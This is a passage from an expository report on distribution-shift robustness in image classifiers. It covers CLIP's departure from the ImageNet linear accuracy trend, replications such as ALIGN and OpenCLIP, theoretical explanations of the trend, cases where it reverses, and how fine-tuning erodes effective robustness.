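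To test this idea, the team first fitted a linear probe on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. This raised ImageNet accuracy by almost ten percentage points but did not improve average accuracy on the seven shifted datasets.

The CLIP paper qualifies this explanation in a footnote. A zero-shot model can still exploit misleading patterns that its pretraining images share with the test images. If snowploughs nearly always appear in snow, both on the web and in a test set, CLIP could score well by recognising the snow instead of the snowplough, and the test would not reveal it. Zero-shot use therefore protects a model from the peculiarities of ImageNet but not from those of web photographs in general, and most of the shifted test sets consist of images from the web.

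Radford and colleagues did not claim to have shown that training on ImageNet causes poor robustness. CLIP differs from ResNet-101 in several other ways, including the size and diversity of its training data and its use of natural language as supervision. They noted that either of these could make a model more robust, whether it is used zero-shot or fine-tuned. Comparing finished models cannot separate these explanations because the models differ in several ways at once. Taori and colleagues could not isolate what helped some of their 30 models trained on extra data for the same reason. Pham and colleagues, who repeated the comparison with a larger model, also warned that their evidence was correlational, not causal.

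In the post, OpenAI also reported that zero-shot CLIP reached only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that small networks have long classified almost perfectly. OpenAI described this as poor generalization to images that the pretraining data do not cover. A high score on the ImageNet variants, such as sketches, therefore does not guarantee good performance on every new kind of image.

### A second trend

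OpenAI trained CLIP in several sizes. Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy rises from 59.6% for a version with a ResNet-50 image encoder to 76.2% for the largest Vision Transformer, which takes images at a higher resolution. On logit axes, the zero-shot models fall along their own line, above the line for ImageNet models. This is better evidence than a single outlier would be, because a lucky training run or an unusual architecture could hardly raise the whole family. ImageNet accuracy still predicts accuracy under distribution shift among CLIP models, but the prediction requires a different line from the one for ImageNet models.

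Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, studied how accuracy on both kinds of test improves with the amount of computation spent on training. They fitted curves of the form

E = β · C^α

where E is the error rate, C is the computation, and β and α are fitted constants. (This β is unrelated to the baseline function β(x).) For OpenAI's models, α was −0.16 on ImageNet and −0.24 on the shifted sets. Ten times the computation would therefore cut the ImageNet error by about 31% and the shifted error by about 42%. So larger CLIP models were catching up on the shifted sets as well as improving overall. The main fit rests on just three models, however, and OpenAI's private training data prevented Cherti and colleagues from adding more.

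### ALIGN and BASIC

Google published the first replication within weeks. In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained ALIGN with the same kind of contrastive loss on 1.8 billion pairs of images and alt-text, the description that a web page supplies for an image. OpenAI had built its dataset around a list of common visual concepts from English Wikipedia, whereas Jia and colleagues took alt-text largely as they found it. They dropped any text that was shared by more than ten images, very short, very long or full of rare words. Plenty of noise remained, such as "thumbnail for version as of 21".

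Pham and colleagues then scaled the method up further with a model called BASIC. It has 3 billion weights, trained on 6.6 billion pairs in batches of 65,536. Both models were tested zero-shot, with CLIP's prompts:

| Test set | ALIGN | BASIC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.4% | 85.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.1% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 64.8% | 76.1% |
| ObjectNet | 72.2% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 92.2% | 95.7% |
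| ImageNet-A | 75.8% | 85.6% |

ALIGN has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP and the same ImageNet-V2 score, and its other scores are all within five points of CLIP's. It is a convincing replication because much else differed, including the team, the data collection and both encoders. ALIGN's image encoder is EfficientNet-L2, the same architecture as the Noisy Student model that was only 1.1 points above the old line on ImageNet-V2, so the departure does not depend on the Vision Transformer.

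Test images leaking into the training data are also unlikely to explain ALIGN's ImageNet results, since Jia and colleagues removed training images that were near-copies of test images in their evaluation datasets. Pham and colleagues also filtered their training data for images similar to test images.

BASIC extends the trend to much higher accuracy. It scored 80.6% on ImageNet-V2, about the same as the Noisy Student model, despite having lower accuracy on ImageNet (85.7% compared with 88.3%). Pham and colleagues plotted BASIC, CLIP and ALIGN against 200 ImageNet-trained models and fitted a separate curve to the zero-shot models. If extended upwards, the curve reaches equal accuracy on ImageNet and the shifted test sets at about 91%, the point at which they predicted zero-shot models would become ideally robust.

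That forecast is too optimistic because the vertical axis averages five test sets, three of which have the model choose among 200 classes or fewer, while the horizontal axis uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Equal accuracy on the two axes therefore doesn't mean that the shift doesn't reduce accuracy. BASIC averages 84.1% over the five sets, only 1.6 points below its ImageNet accuracy, but it loses 5.1 points on ImageNet-V2 and 9.6 on ImageNet-Sketch, the two sets that keep all the classes.

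BASIC is also a less direct replication than ALIGN. About 5 billion of its pairs came from a newer version of JFT, Google's private labelled dataset, with the class labels joined into captions. Its image encoder first trained as an ordinary classifier on the same labels. Cherti and colleagues note that researchers have found a matching JFT class for 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. So although BASIC used no ImageNet training labels, it had plenty of labelled data for nearly the same categories. Despite its gains on the ImageNet variants, it scored 40.3% on MNIST, less than half of CLIP's result.

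### OpenCLIP

Neither OpenAI nor Google released its training data, so outside researchers could not repeat the training. OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation, made this possible together with LAION-400M and LAION-2B, public collections of about 400 million and 2.3 billion image-text pairs taken from a large archive of web pages. Cherti and colleagues followed OpenAI's architectures and most of its training settings, using up to 1,520 graphics processors at a time. Their zero-shot ImageNet accuracies were close to OpenAI's:

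| Image encoder | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 62.9% | 65.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 67.1% | – |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 72.8% | 75.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | – | – | 78.0% |

The encoders are Vision Transformers in increasing order of size. Two training runs with identical settings differed by 0.4 points, so the difference between the first two figures for ViT-B/32 is negligible, but the 2.7-point difference for ViT-L/14 is not. OpenAI's data gave better ImageNet results for ViT-L/14 until the LAION models were trained on more pairs and for longer.

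As the OpenCLIP models became more accurate on ImageNet, they improved on the shifted sets at a similar pace. The fitted exponents were −0.11 for ImageNet error and −0.13 for error on the shifted sets, so ten times the computation would cut them by about 22% and 26%, respectively. Shifted accuracy caught up more slowly than it had among OpenAI's models. Since the architectures were identical and the training settings nearly so, Cherti and colleagues attribute the different scaling to the training data. They suggest that OpenAI's selection method may have made its training images more similar to ImageNet's.

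OpenCLIP is not entirely independent of CLIP, because LAION's makers used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to filter the data, keeping only pairs whose text and image it scored as similar enough. This filtering could have passed some of CLIP's behaviour to the new models, which is a reason to give ALIGN more weight as an independent confirmation.

Models trained on much smaller datasets also depart from the trend. *Interpreting CLIP* compared zero-shot models trained on OpenAI's data, on both LAION sets and on several others, including YFCC-15M and CC-12M, which have roughly 15 and 12 million pairs. For each architecture, these models were more robust to the ImageNet shifts than fine-tuned or supervised ones. Evidently a model can rise above the old trend line without hundreds of millions of training pairs, although it needs them to match CLIP's accuracy. The exception was models trained on ImageNet-Captions,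 which pairs ImageNet's own images with text. These were not robust, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) also found them close to the trend for ordinary classifiers.

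## When the trend holds and why, 2021 onwards

In July 2021, six months after CLIP's release, Miller and colleagues published the broadest study of the linear trend. They included two CLIP models, which they knew to be exceptions, in some of their tests, but most of the study concerns models trained in the ordinary way. Earlier researchers had seen the trend mainly among neural networks tested on rebuilt benchmarks and variants of ImageNet, so it could have been a quirk of those datasets.

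### More than 3,000 models

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations on them and on checkpoints saved during training. For each pair of data distributions, they trained many models on one, tested them on fresh samples from both, and plotted the two accuracies on probit axes. The models included convolutional networks, Vision Transformers, and much older methods such as random forests and nearest neighbours, which labels an image based on the training images most similar to it.

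| Training data | Shifted test set | r² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW (satellite images, 2002–2013) | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region of the world | 0.984 | 162 |
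| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | Changed lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), after pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Most of these fits are excellent. Miller and colleagues also count iWildCam among the precise trends, but the line for models trained from scratch leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

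Several changes to a model or its training altered its accuracy but kept it on the line. On CIFAR-10.2, the team varied model size, regularization and the optimization algorithm, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets containing between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10. The models moved up or down the same line each time, with an r² of 0.99. The result was the same on CINIC-10, the fog images, YCB-Objects and FMoW. Taori and colleagues had seen this with random subsets of ImageNet, and the team now found it on other benchmarks, with training sets as small as 500 images.

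Existing theory could not have predicted such regularity. The standard results limit the difference between a model's two accuracies by some distance d between the two distributions D and D′:

|acc₁(f) − acc₂(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

As before, acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. If a shift costs one model 12 points, d must be at least 0.12, and the inequality then allows another model's acc₂ to fall anywhere in a band at least 24 points wide, centered on its acc₁. On ImageNet-V2, however, real models stay within about one point of a single curve.

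Miller and colleagues turned their finding into a conjecture. For a shift such as CIFAR-10 to its 2018 reproduction, ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, or the satellite shift, they propose that some fixed slope and offset satisfy

| Φ( slope · Φ⁻¹(acc₁(f)) + offset ) − acc₂(f) | ≤ 0.01

for every model f trained by empirical risk minimization on the reference training distribution. Empirical risk minimization is ordinary training, which adjusts a model to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. The restriction to a single training distribution is essential. CLIP learned from other data, so it does not contradict the conjecture, however far above the line it lands.

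The conjecture also needs some restriction on how models are built, because a useless trick can put a model above the line. The trick is to use a model f's answer on each image with probability p and otherwise pick one of the C classes at random. Accuracy on either test is then p · acc(f) + (1 − p)/C, so varying p traces a straight line in raw accuracies. The trend is straight only on the probit scale, and in raw accuracies it curves below the mixtures. On the invented line from the start of the report, logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 0.6, a model with 90% ID accuracy has 83.2% OOD accuracy. Mixing its answers half and half with random guesses among 1,000 classes lowers these to about 45% and 42%. The line predicts only 31% OOD accuracy at that level, so the mixture has an effective robustness of more than ten points despite losing half its accuracy. Apart from this trick, Miller and colleagues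 knew of no model trained only on the reference data that substantially violated the conjecture.

### Shifts without a clean line

The trend clearly fails on Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. The task is to decide whether a small patch contains any tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data, where staff stain and photograph the tissue differently. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%.

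This scatter remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs, so random variation between training runs does not fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation reduced the scatter considerably but did not remove it. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide or hospital are similar, which would leave the test set with far fewer independent cases than patches. The team simulated this on CIFAR-10 by filling datasets with altered copies of a few images. Reducing the test set's effective size in this way scattered the OOD accuracies much more than reducing the training set's.

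The trend also failed for some simple corruptions. When the team added isotropic Gaussian noise (random noise of equal strength in every direction) to CIFAR-10 images, r² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that it was strongest in the directions where the images vary most. They tried this because of a mathematical model of the line, described below.

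### Pretrained models on other benchmarks

Like CLIP, ordinary ImageNet classifiers also left a trend when used without task-specific training. Every CIFAR-10 class has a counterpart in ImageNet, so Miller and colleagues could test ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. They enlarged the pictures and accepted only answers from the relevant classes. In accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, these classifiers followed a different line from models trained on CIFAR-10, one closer to equal accuracy on the two test sets.

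However, they did not reach equal accuracy. Nothing in the ImageNet classifiers' training favoured the old CIFAR-10 pictures, so the remaining gap suggests that the new pictures are somewhat harder for current models, even though people do about equally well on both. Bias from training on CIFAR-10 therefore probably explains only part of the usual drop.

The two CLIP models were only slightly above the ordinary CIFAR-10 line and below the ImageNet classifiers. A supervised ImageNet network can therefore be further above the CIFAR-10 line than CLIP, even though it is on the line when tested on ImageNet-V2. The sample is small, but it is evidence against treating CLIP's large lead on the ImageNet variants as a fixed property of the model.

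Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned became more accurate on both tests. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW they stayed on the line of models trained from scratch, but on iWildCam they followed a different line, whose position also seemed to depend on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that networks learn from ImageNet's varied photographs to ignore the camera's viewpoint. This would help with wildlife cameras in new places (iWildCam) but not with satellite images (FMoW), which are all taken from directly above.

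### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues also offer a simple model in which the line follows from a short calculation. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example x is a list of d numbers. Examples of the first class scatter around a mean μ and examples of the second around −μ, with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. The shift changes both the mean and the spread:

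μ′ = aμ + bΔ and σ′ = cσ

Here a, b and c are positive constants and Δ is a random unit vector. The original signal is weaker when a is below one, and the noise is greater when c is above one. The constant b controls how far the classes move along Δ, a direction unrelated to the original task.

A linear classifier θ predicts the sign of θ·x, so it is right when y(θ·x) is positive. That quantity has a normal distribution with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The classifier's ID accuracy is therefore

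acc₁(θ) = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

Substituting μ′ and σ′ gives the OOD accuracy on the probit scale:

Φ⁻¹(acc₂(θ)) = (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁(θ)) + (b/(cσ)) · cos(θ, Δ)

The first term is a straight line with slope a/c. The second depends on the angle between the classifier and the direction of the shift, and would scatter models around the line if it were large. But if θ comes only from the original training data, it is independent of Δ, and two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The probability that the cosine exceeds t in size is at most 2·exp(−dt²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives Theorem 1, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

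| Φ⁻¹(acc₂(θ)) − (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁(θ)) | ≤ (b/(cσ)) · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / d )

In 100,000 dimensions, the number used in the team's simulation, the cosine stays below 0.009 in absolute value with 95% probability, so the scatter is tiny. Training for longer, adding data from the same source or changing the loss function can turn θ towards or away from μ, but gives no information about Δ. Such changes therefore move the classifier along the line, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

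Suppose the slope is 0.7. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.645, so its probit on the shifted test is about 1.15, which corresponds to 87.5% accuracy. Now suppose that training on other data gives the classifier a cosine of 0.25 with the shift direction, and that b/(cσ) is 2. The second term adds 0.5 to the probit, bringing it to 1.65, and OOD accuracy rises to about 95% while ID accuracy stays the same. A cosine of 0.25 is still an angle of more than 75 degrees, but it is about 80 times the typical value for an unrelated direction in 100,000 dimensions.

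This is how pretraining can lift a model above the line. Miller and colleagues note that data from a different distribution may contain information about Δ, in which case θ and Δ are no longer independent and the theorem does not apply. More data from the original source cannot have this effect. With a cosine of −0.25, the formula would put the same classifier's OOD accuracy lower, at about 74%, so an improvement is not guaranteed.

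The theoretical model is far simpler than image classification, with only two classes and a linear classifier. Its line always passes through 50% accuracy on both tests, whereas the lines fitted to real models need an offset. Nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the predicted line in the simulation, although the theorem does not cover them. No one can directly measure Δ for a real change of dataset, so the theorem gives only a possible explanation for CLIP's departure from the trend.

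The Gaussian model did make one prediction that the team could test. Suppose the original data vary more in some directions than in others, with covariance matrix Σ, and the shift adds isotropic noise of variance s². The classifier's probit is then multiplied by

1 / √( 1 + s²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ) )

This factor differs between classifiers. Those that rely on directions in which the data vary little lose the most, because the noise is large compared with the variation there. With s² = 0.3, a classifier whose direction has a data variance of 1 keeps 88% of its probit, while one whose direction has a variance of 0.1 keeps only 50%. If both start at 95% accuracy, they end at about 92.5% and 79.5%, so no single line can fit both. When the noise has a covariance proportional to Σ, the factor is the same for every classifier, and they fall on one line again. The rise in r² from 0.44 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10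 matches this prediction, which supports the model better than its fit to trends that its makers already knew.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the line without assuming anything about the shape of the data. They start from the observation that image classifiers tend to fail on the same images. They define the dominance probability of two models as the chance that the less accurate one is right and the more accurate one is wrong on the same image. If this probability is zero for every pair, the models are "ordered", and each correctly classifies every image that the less accurate models do, plus some more.

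Take three ordered models, and let u be the share of ID images that the middle model adds to what the weakest gets right, and v the further share that the strongest adds. On the shifted test set these shares become s₁u and s₂v. The line from the weakest to the middle model then has slope s₁, and the line from the middle to the strongest has slope s₂. The middle model's distance from the straight line through the other two is

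|s₁ − s₂| · uv / (u + v)

The three models' points therefore lie nearly on a straight line whenever the shift changes both shares by similar factors. Images that all three models get right, or all three get wrong, do not affect this, because a change in their number moves the three points up or down together.

Mania and Sra checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet models. All dominance probabilities were below 9%, and 76% were below 5%. For every combination of three models, they then measured how often each pattern of right and wrong answers occurred when the three disagreed. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, these frequencies fell by at most 31% and rose by at most 38%, apart from an allowance of less than one percentage point. For ordered models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, these limits imply that the middle model lies within 5.5 points of the line through the other two.

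Neither condition is enough alone. Three models that score 60%, 70% and 80% on the original test can fall far from a line on the new one if either condition fails. If the models are ordered but the shift has no limit, they could score 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line through the other two. If the shift stays within the measured limits but the models make mistakes independently, they could score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16 points off.

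These guarantees are looser than the fit they are meant to explain, since no model is more than one point from the probit line on ImageNet-V2. Mania and Sra suspect that the probit scale has no special significance, because two straight segments through the raw accuracies fit almost as well, with an r² of 0.997 compared with 0.998. Their assumptions are weaker than those Recht and colleagues used in 2018 to illustrate how a line could result from a changed mixture of easy and hard images.

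They revised the paper in February 2021 and added a guess that CLIP was not similar to earlier models, which would allow it to depart from the line even when the two test distributions are close. Another possibility was that CLIP correctly classified groups of images that are much more common in ImageNet-V2 than in ImageNet, which would mean the shift was larger than the older models' results had shown. They analysed neither possibility, and did not know whether ordinary models resemble each other because of their training data, their design or something else. The results of Miller and colleagues suggest that the data is the reason, since nearest neighbours and neural networks have little else in common and still follow the same line on several shifts.

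### Falling lines

Both explanations allow for shifts on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. The usual cause is a spurious feature, a pattern that helps predict the label in the training data but misleads elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows photographed on pasture and camels on desert sand. A model trained on such photos may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal.

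Suppose an animal's shape correctly identifies it in 80% of both ID and OOD images, while the background does so in 90% of ID images but only 10% of OOD images. A model that uses the background for a randomly chosen share w of images, and shape for the rest, has an ID accuracy of 80 + 10w percent and an OOD accuracy of 80 − 70w percent. As w increases, ID accuracy rises and OOD accuracy falls, so the line relating them slopes downward. If the background were instead right for 85% of OOD images, OOD accuracy would be 80 + 5w percent, and the line would rise even though every gain came from a spurious feature. The line falls only if the background is less reliable than the shape on OOD images.

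In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues found that OOD accuracy can fall as ID accuracy rises in practice. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so the team also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These layers covered a wider range of ID accuracy, and OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

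Wenzel and colleagues had earlier tested many architectures on this dataset and found only a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and widely varying OOD accuracies. Teney and colleagues reproduced that pattern from their own results by keeping only the models trained for ten passes and plotting all ten networks together. They argue that researchers who pick models for high ID accuracy, as many benchmarks recommend, discard the models that would reveal a trade-off.

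Camelyon17 had no reliable trend to begin with, and the clearest patterns there depend on models trained to differ from one another. The additional experiments are harder to dismiss because they used standard training methods and found inverse correlations, to some extent, on four of five further datasets. Teney and colleagues also prove, for linear regression, that adding a spurious feature to a model can lower its ID error while raising its OOD error. They do not claim to know how common such cases are. The shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 is among the mildest in their informal ordering by size, and they too expect OOD performance to rise with ID performance there.

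Noisy labels can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted whether a digit was below five, then flipped some of the labels at random. They trained networks on this task until the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. OOD accuracy, measured on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label, rose with ID accuracy when few training labels were wrong but fell as ID accuracy rose when many were.

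The team repeated the experiment with more than 400 models on satellite images, tying the label to the geographic region and adding label noise with probability 0.5. Models that had memorised the noisy labels showed a negative correlation. Without noise the correlation was positive, so the spurious link to the region was not enough by itself to make it negative. The correlation was also positive, though weaker, when the team stopped training before the models had memorised everything.

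Memorising a wrong label is harmful because the model has to find some irrelevant detail that sets the example apart. Suppose a linear classifier gives weights of size between m and M to k irrelevant features, and the shift tends to move those features against the weights, with average strength g. The classifier's score then falls by at least gmk on average, while random variation in the sum, with spread σ per feature, grows only with the square root of k. For a positive example that the classifier gets right with a score of at most C, Sanyal and colleagues show that the probability of an error after the shift is at least

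1 − exp( −(gmk − C)² / (2kσ²M²) )

provided that gmk is at least C. With enough irrelevant features, an error becomes almost certain. In terms of the Gaussian model, the classifier has a negative cosine with the shift, which is the opposite of what helpful pretraining would give it. More data can make matters worse, since a larger dataset with the same rate of label noise contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the team's linear simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

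These conditions differ greatly from ImageNet's, where the organisers' own check found very few wrong labels. The result matters more for datasets with heavy label noise, and only for models trained until they have memorised that noise.

### What the test sets leave out

A rising line is weak evidence that models do not rely on spurious features. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular benchmarks show the line because their shifted test sets lack changes that would reduce the accuracy of models relying on such features. The paper derives the conditions under which a shift reveals this reliance, and shows that the line disappears when they hold. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes a condition of this kind in words: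 the misleading correlations must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new data. This matches the cow and camel example, where relying on a background that stayed 85% reliable did no visible harm.

Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues audited still showed the line. They recommend building test sets around events that disrupt old correlations, such as a pandemic. Their argument does not change effective robustness as a measurement, because the distance from a line is the same whatever produced the line. But it does limit what can be inferred from the ImageNet trend about ordinary classifiers, which may depend heavily on backgrounds and other shortcuts that happen to work about as well in the new photographs.

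The linear trend can also disappear when accuracy is measured on the group with the lowest accuracy instead of averaged over all the data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines shifts in which the link between a label and the source of the data changes. Worst-group accuracy on the original data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the shift, although the comparison covers only five training runs. The size of the shift was a much better predictor.

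Average accuracy on a single test set can also hide a subset on which OOD accuracy tends to fall as ID accuracy rises. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a program called OODSelect that searches a shifted test set for a subset of a given size on which ID and OOD accuracy have the lowest possible correlation. They applied it to chest X-rays, with 1,800 models trained on data from some hospital systems and tested on another. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 (77%).

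A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so it matters that the team chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not just selecting hard or mislabelled images. The content of the selected X-rays differed only moderately from that of the full test set. One category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays, compared with 61% of the full set.

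These subsets varied widely in size. On PACS, which contains pictures in several artistic styles and used sketches as the shifted test, OODSelect found a clearly negative correlation for only about 6% of the images. The experiments covered medical images, wildlife photographs, online comments and two collections of everyday objects, but none of the ImageNet test sets on which CLIP had departed from the linear trend.

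## How fine-tuning returns models towards the trend

CLIP's lead over the linear trend mostly disappears once someone trains it on ImageNet. The linear probe that OpenAI's team fitted in 2021 reached 85.4% on ImageNet, a gain of 9.2 points that had taken the field's best models about three years. The small average loss on the seven natural shifts hides differences between the test sets:

| Test set | Change from zero-shot to linear probe |
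|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | +5.8 points |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 points |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 points |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 points |
| Two video sets | No significant change |

The gain on ImageNet-V2 looks like an exception, but it is only what the trend predicts. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted this line to ordinary ImageNet models:

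logit(ImageNet-V2 accuracy) = 0.9225 · logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

Zero-shot CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, and the linear trend predicts 64.2% on ImageNet-V2 for a model with that accuracy. CLIP scored 70.1% there, so its effective robustness was 5.9 points. The linear probe scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 75.9% on ImageNet-V2. The trend predicts 75.8%, so effective robustness fell to 0.1 points.

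OpenAI's team also fitted classifiers on 1, 2, 4 and up to 128 labelled images per class. Those fitted on few images were well above the trend, but their effective robustness shrank as the number of images grew. The classifier with 16 images per class matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but did worse on the shifted sets. Both use the same image features, so the difference comes entirely from the last layer's weights. The team said they did not know whether the probe's ImageNet gain came from spurious patterns, or whether fine-tuning the whole network would have the same effect.

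### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues tested pretrained networks after every pass through the training data during fine-tuning. Most were Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are ResNets that Google had pretrained on ImageNet, on the full ImageNet of about 21,000 classes, or on JFT. They fine-tuned the JFT versions on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. They also fine-tuned BiT models and six other ImageNet-pretrained networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, and used the 2018 reproduction of CIFAR-10 as the shifted test set.

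In each case effective robustness rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined. Networks trained from random weights never rose significantly above the line. By the end of fine-tuning, effective robustness had disappeared on ImageNet-V2 and the new CIFAR-10 images, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Studies that tested only finished models had therefore missed most of the effect.

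Effective robustness fell even while accuracy on the shifted images rose. Suppose a network's accuracy rises from 70% to 82% on ImageNet and from 63% to 72% on ImageNet-V2. That is a gain of nine points on the shifted test, but the accuracy predicted by the linear trend rises 14 points, from about 57% to 71%, so effective robustness drops from almost six points to less than one.

The height of the peak depended on several things:

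- **Pretraining data.** Peaks were higher after pretraining on the full ImageNet than on the usual 1,000 classes, and higher still with JFT. With random fractions of JFT, more data helped up to a point. The team suspect that the later plateau arose because they had fixed the number of training steps.
- **Model size.** Larger networks reached higher peaks.
- **Order of training.** A BiT model pretrained on the full ImageNet lost about one point of peak effective robustness on CIFAR-10 if it had an extra round of training on the 1,000-class ImageNet in between.
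- **Difficulty of the examples.** Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher peak than fine-tuning on the 5,000 easiest, but either choice gave lower final accuracy than 5,000 random images.

The team also tested a JFT-trained BiT model without fine-tuning, by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. Its ImageNet accuracy was about five points below CLIP's, but it had the same effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. This model learned from class labels, not captions, so the absence of ImageNet training probably accounts for much of CLIP's effective robustness on that dataset.

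At their peak, these networks also made different mistakes from ordinary models. The ordinary models all misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. The best BiT model got 10% of those right, 237 images spread over 198 classes, and the team found no pattern in them by eye. Mania and Sra had explained the linear trend partly by models failing on the same images. This condition no longer held for these networks at their peak, but it held again for the BiT model after full fine-tuning. CLIP with a linear probe still made unusual mistakes even though its effective robustness was close to zero, so making different mistakes is not enough to put a model above the line.

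None of the remedies that Andreassen and colleagues tried preserved high effective robustness at high accuracy. In one experiment, they tested whether the networks were forgetting their pretraining. The ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% as it learned CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the training kept that accuracy at 63% but preserved none of the effective robustness.

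### How fine-tuning can distort features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, offer a mathematical account of how fine-tuning can do harm. They study a network with two linear layers. A matrix B turns an input x into features, and a "head" v combines the features into a prediction, vᵀBx. Training reduces the squared error on examples xᵢ with correct outputs yᵢ:

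L(v, B) = Σᵢ (vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient with respect to the features is

∇L = 2 Σᵢ (vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ) · v xᵢᵀ

Every term ends in a training input xᵢ. If a direction u is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then xᵢᵀu is zero and fine-tuning leaves Bu unchanged. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features for inputs like the training data but not for inputs in new directions, and both must use the same head.

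A small invented example shows how fine-tuning can damage a pretrained feature. Inputs have two coordinates, the correct output is 20x₁ + 20x₂, and pretraining has produced the single feature 3x₁ + 3x₂, which only needs to be multiplied by 20/3. In all of the training examples, x₂ is zero. A linear probe keeps the feature fixed and learns a head of 20/3, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning with a head that starts at zero changes both the head v and the feature's first weight b₁. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 9, so training stops at v = 4 and b₁ = 5, where the product is the required 20. The second weight stays at 3 because x₂ is always zero in training. The network therefore predicts 20x₁ + 12x₂, which is correct on the training distribution but underestimates the contribution of x₂ by 40% when x₂ is not zero.

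Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the pretrained features are good and the shifted data include directions absent from the training data, the OOD error of fine-tuning stays above a fixed bound throughout training, so stopping early does not help. The bound is higher when the initial head is further from the correct one. This suggests fitting a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model from there (LP-FT). In the example, the probed head already fits the training data, so fine-tuning changes nothing. When the features are flawed, fine-tuning can still correct them for the training distribution, which a probe alone cannot do.

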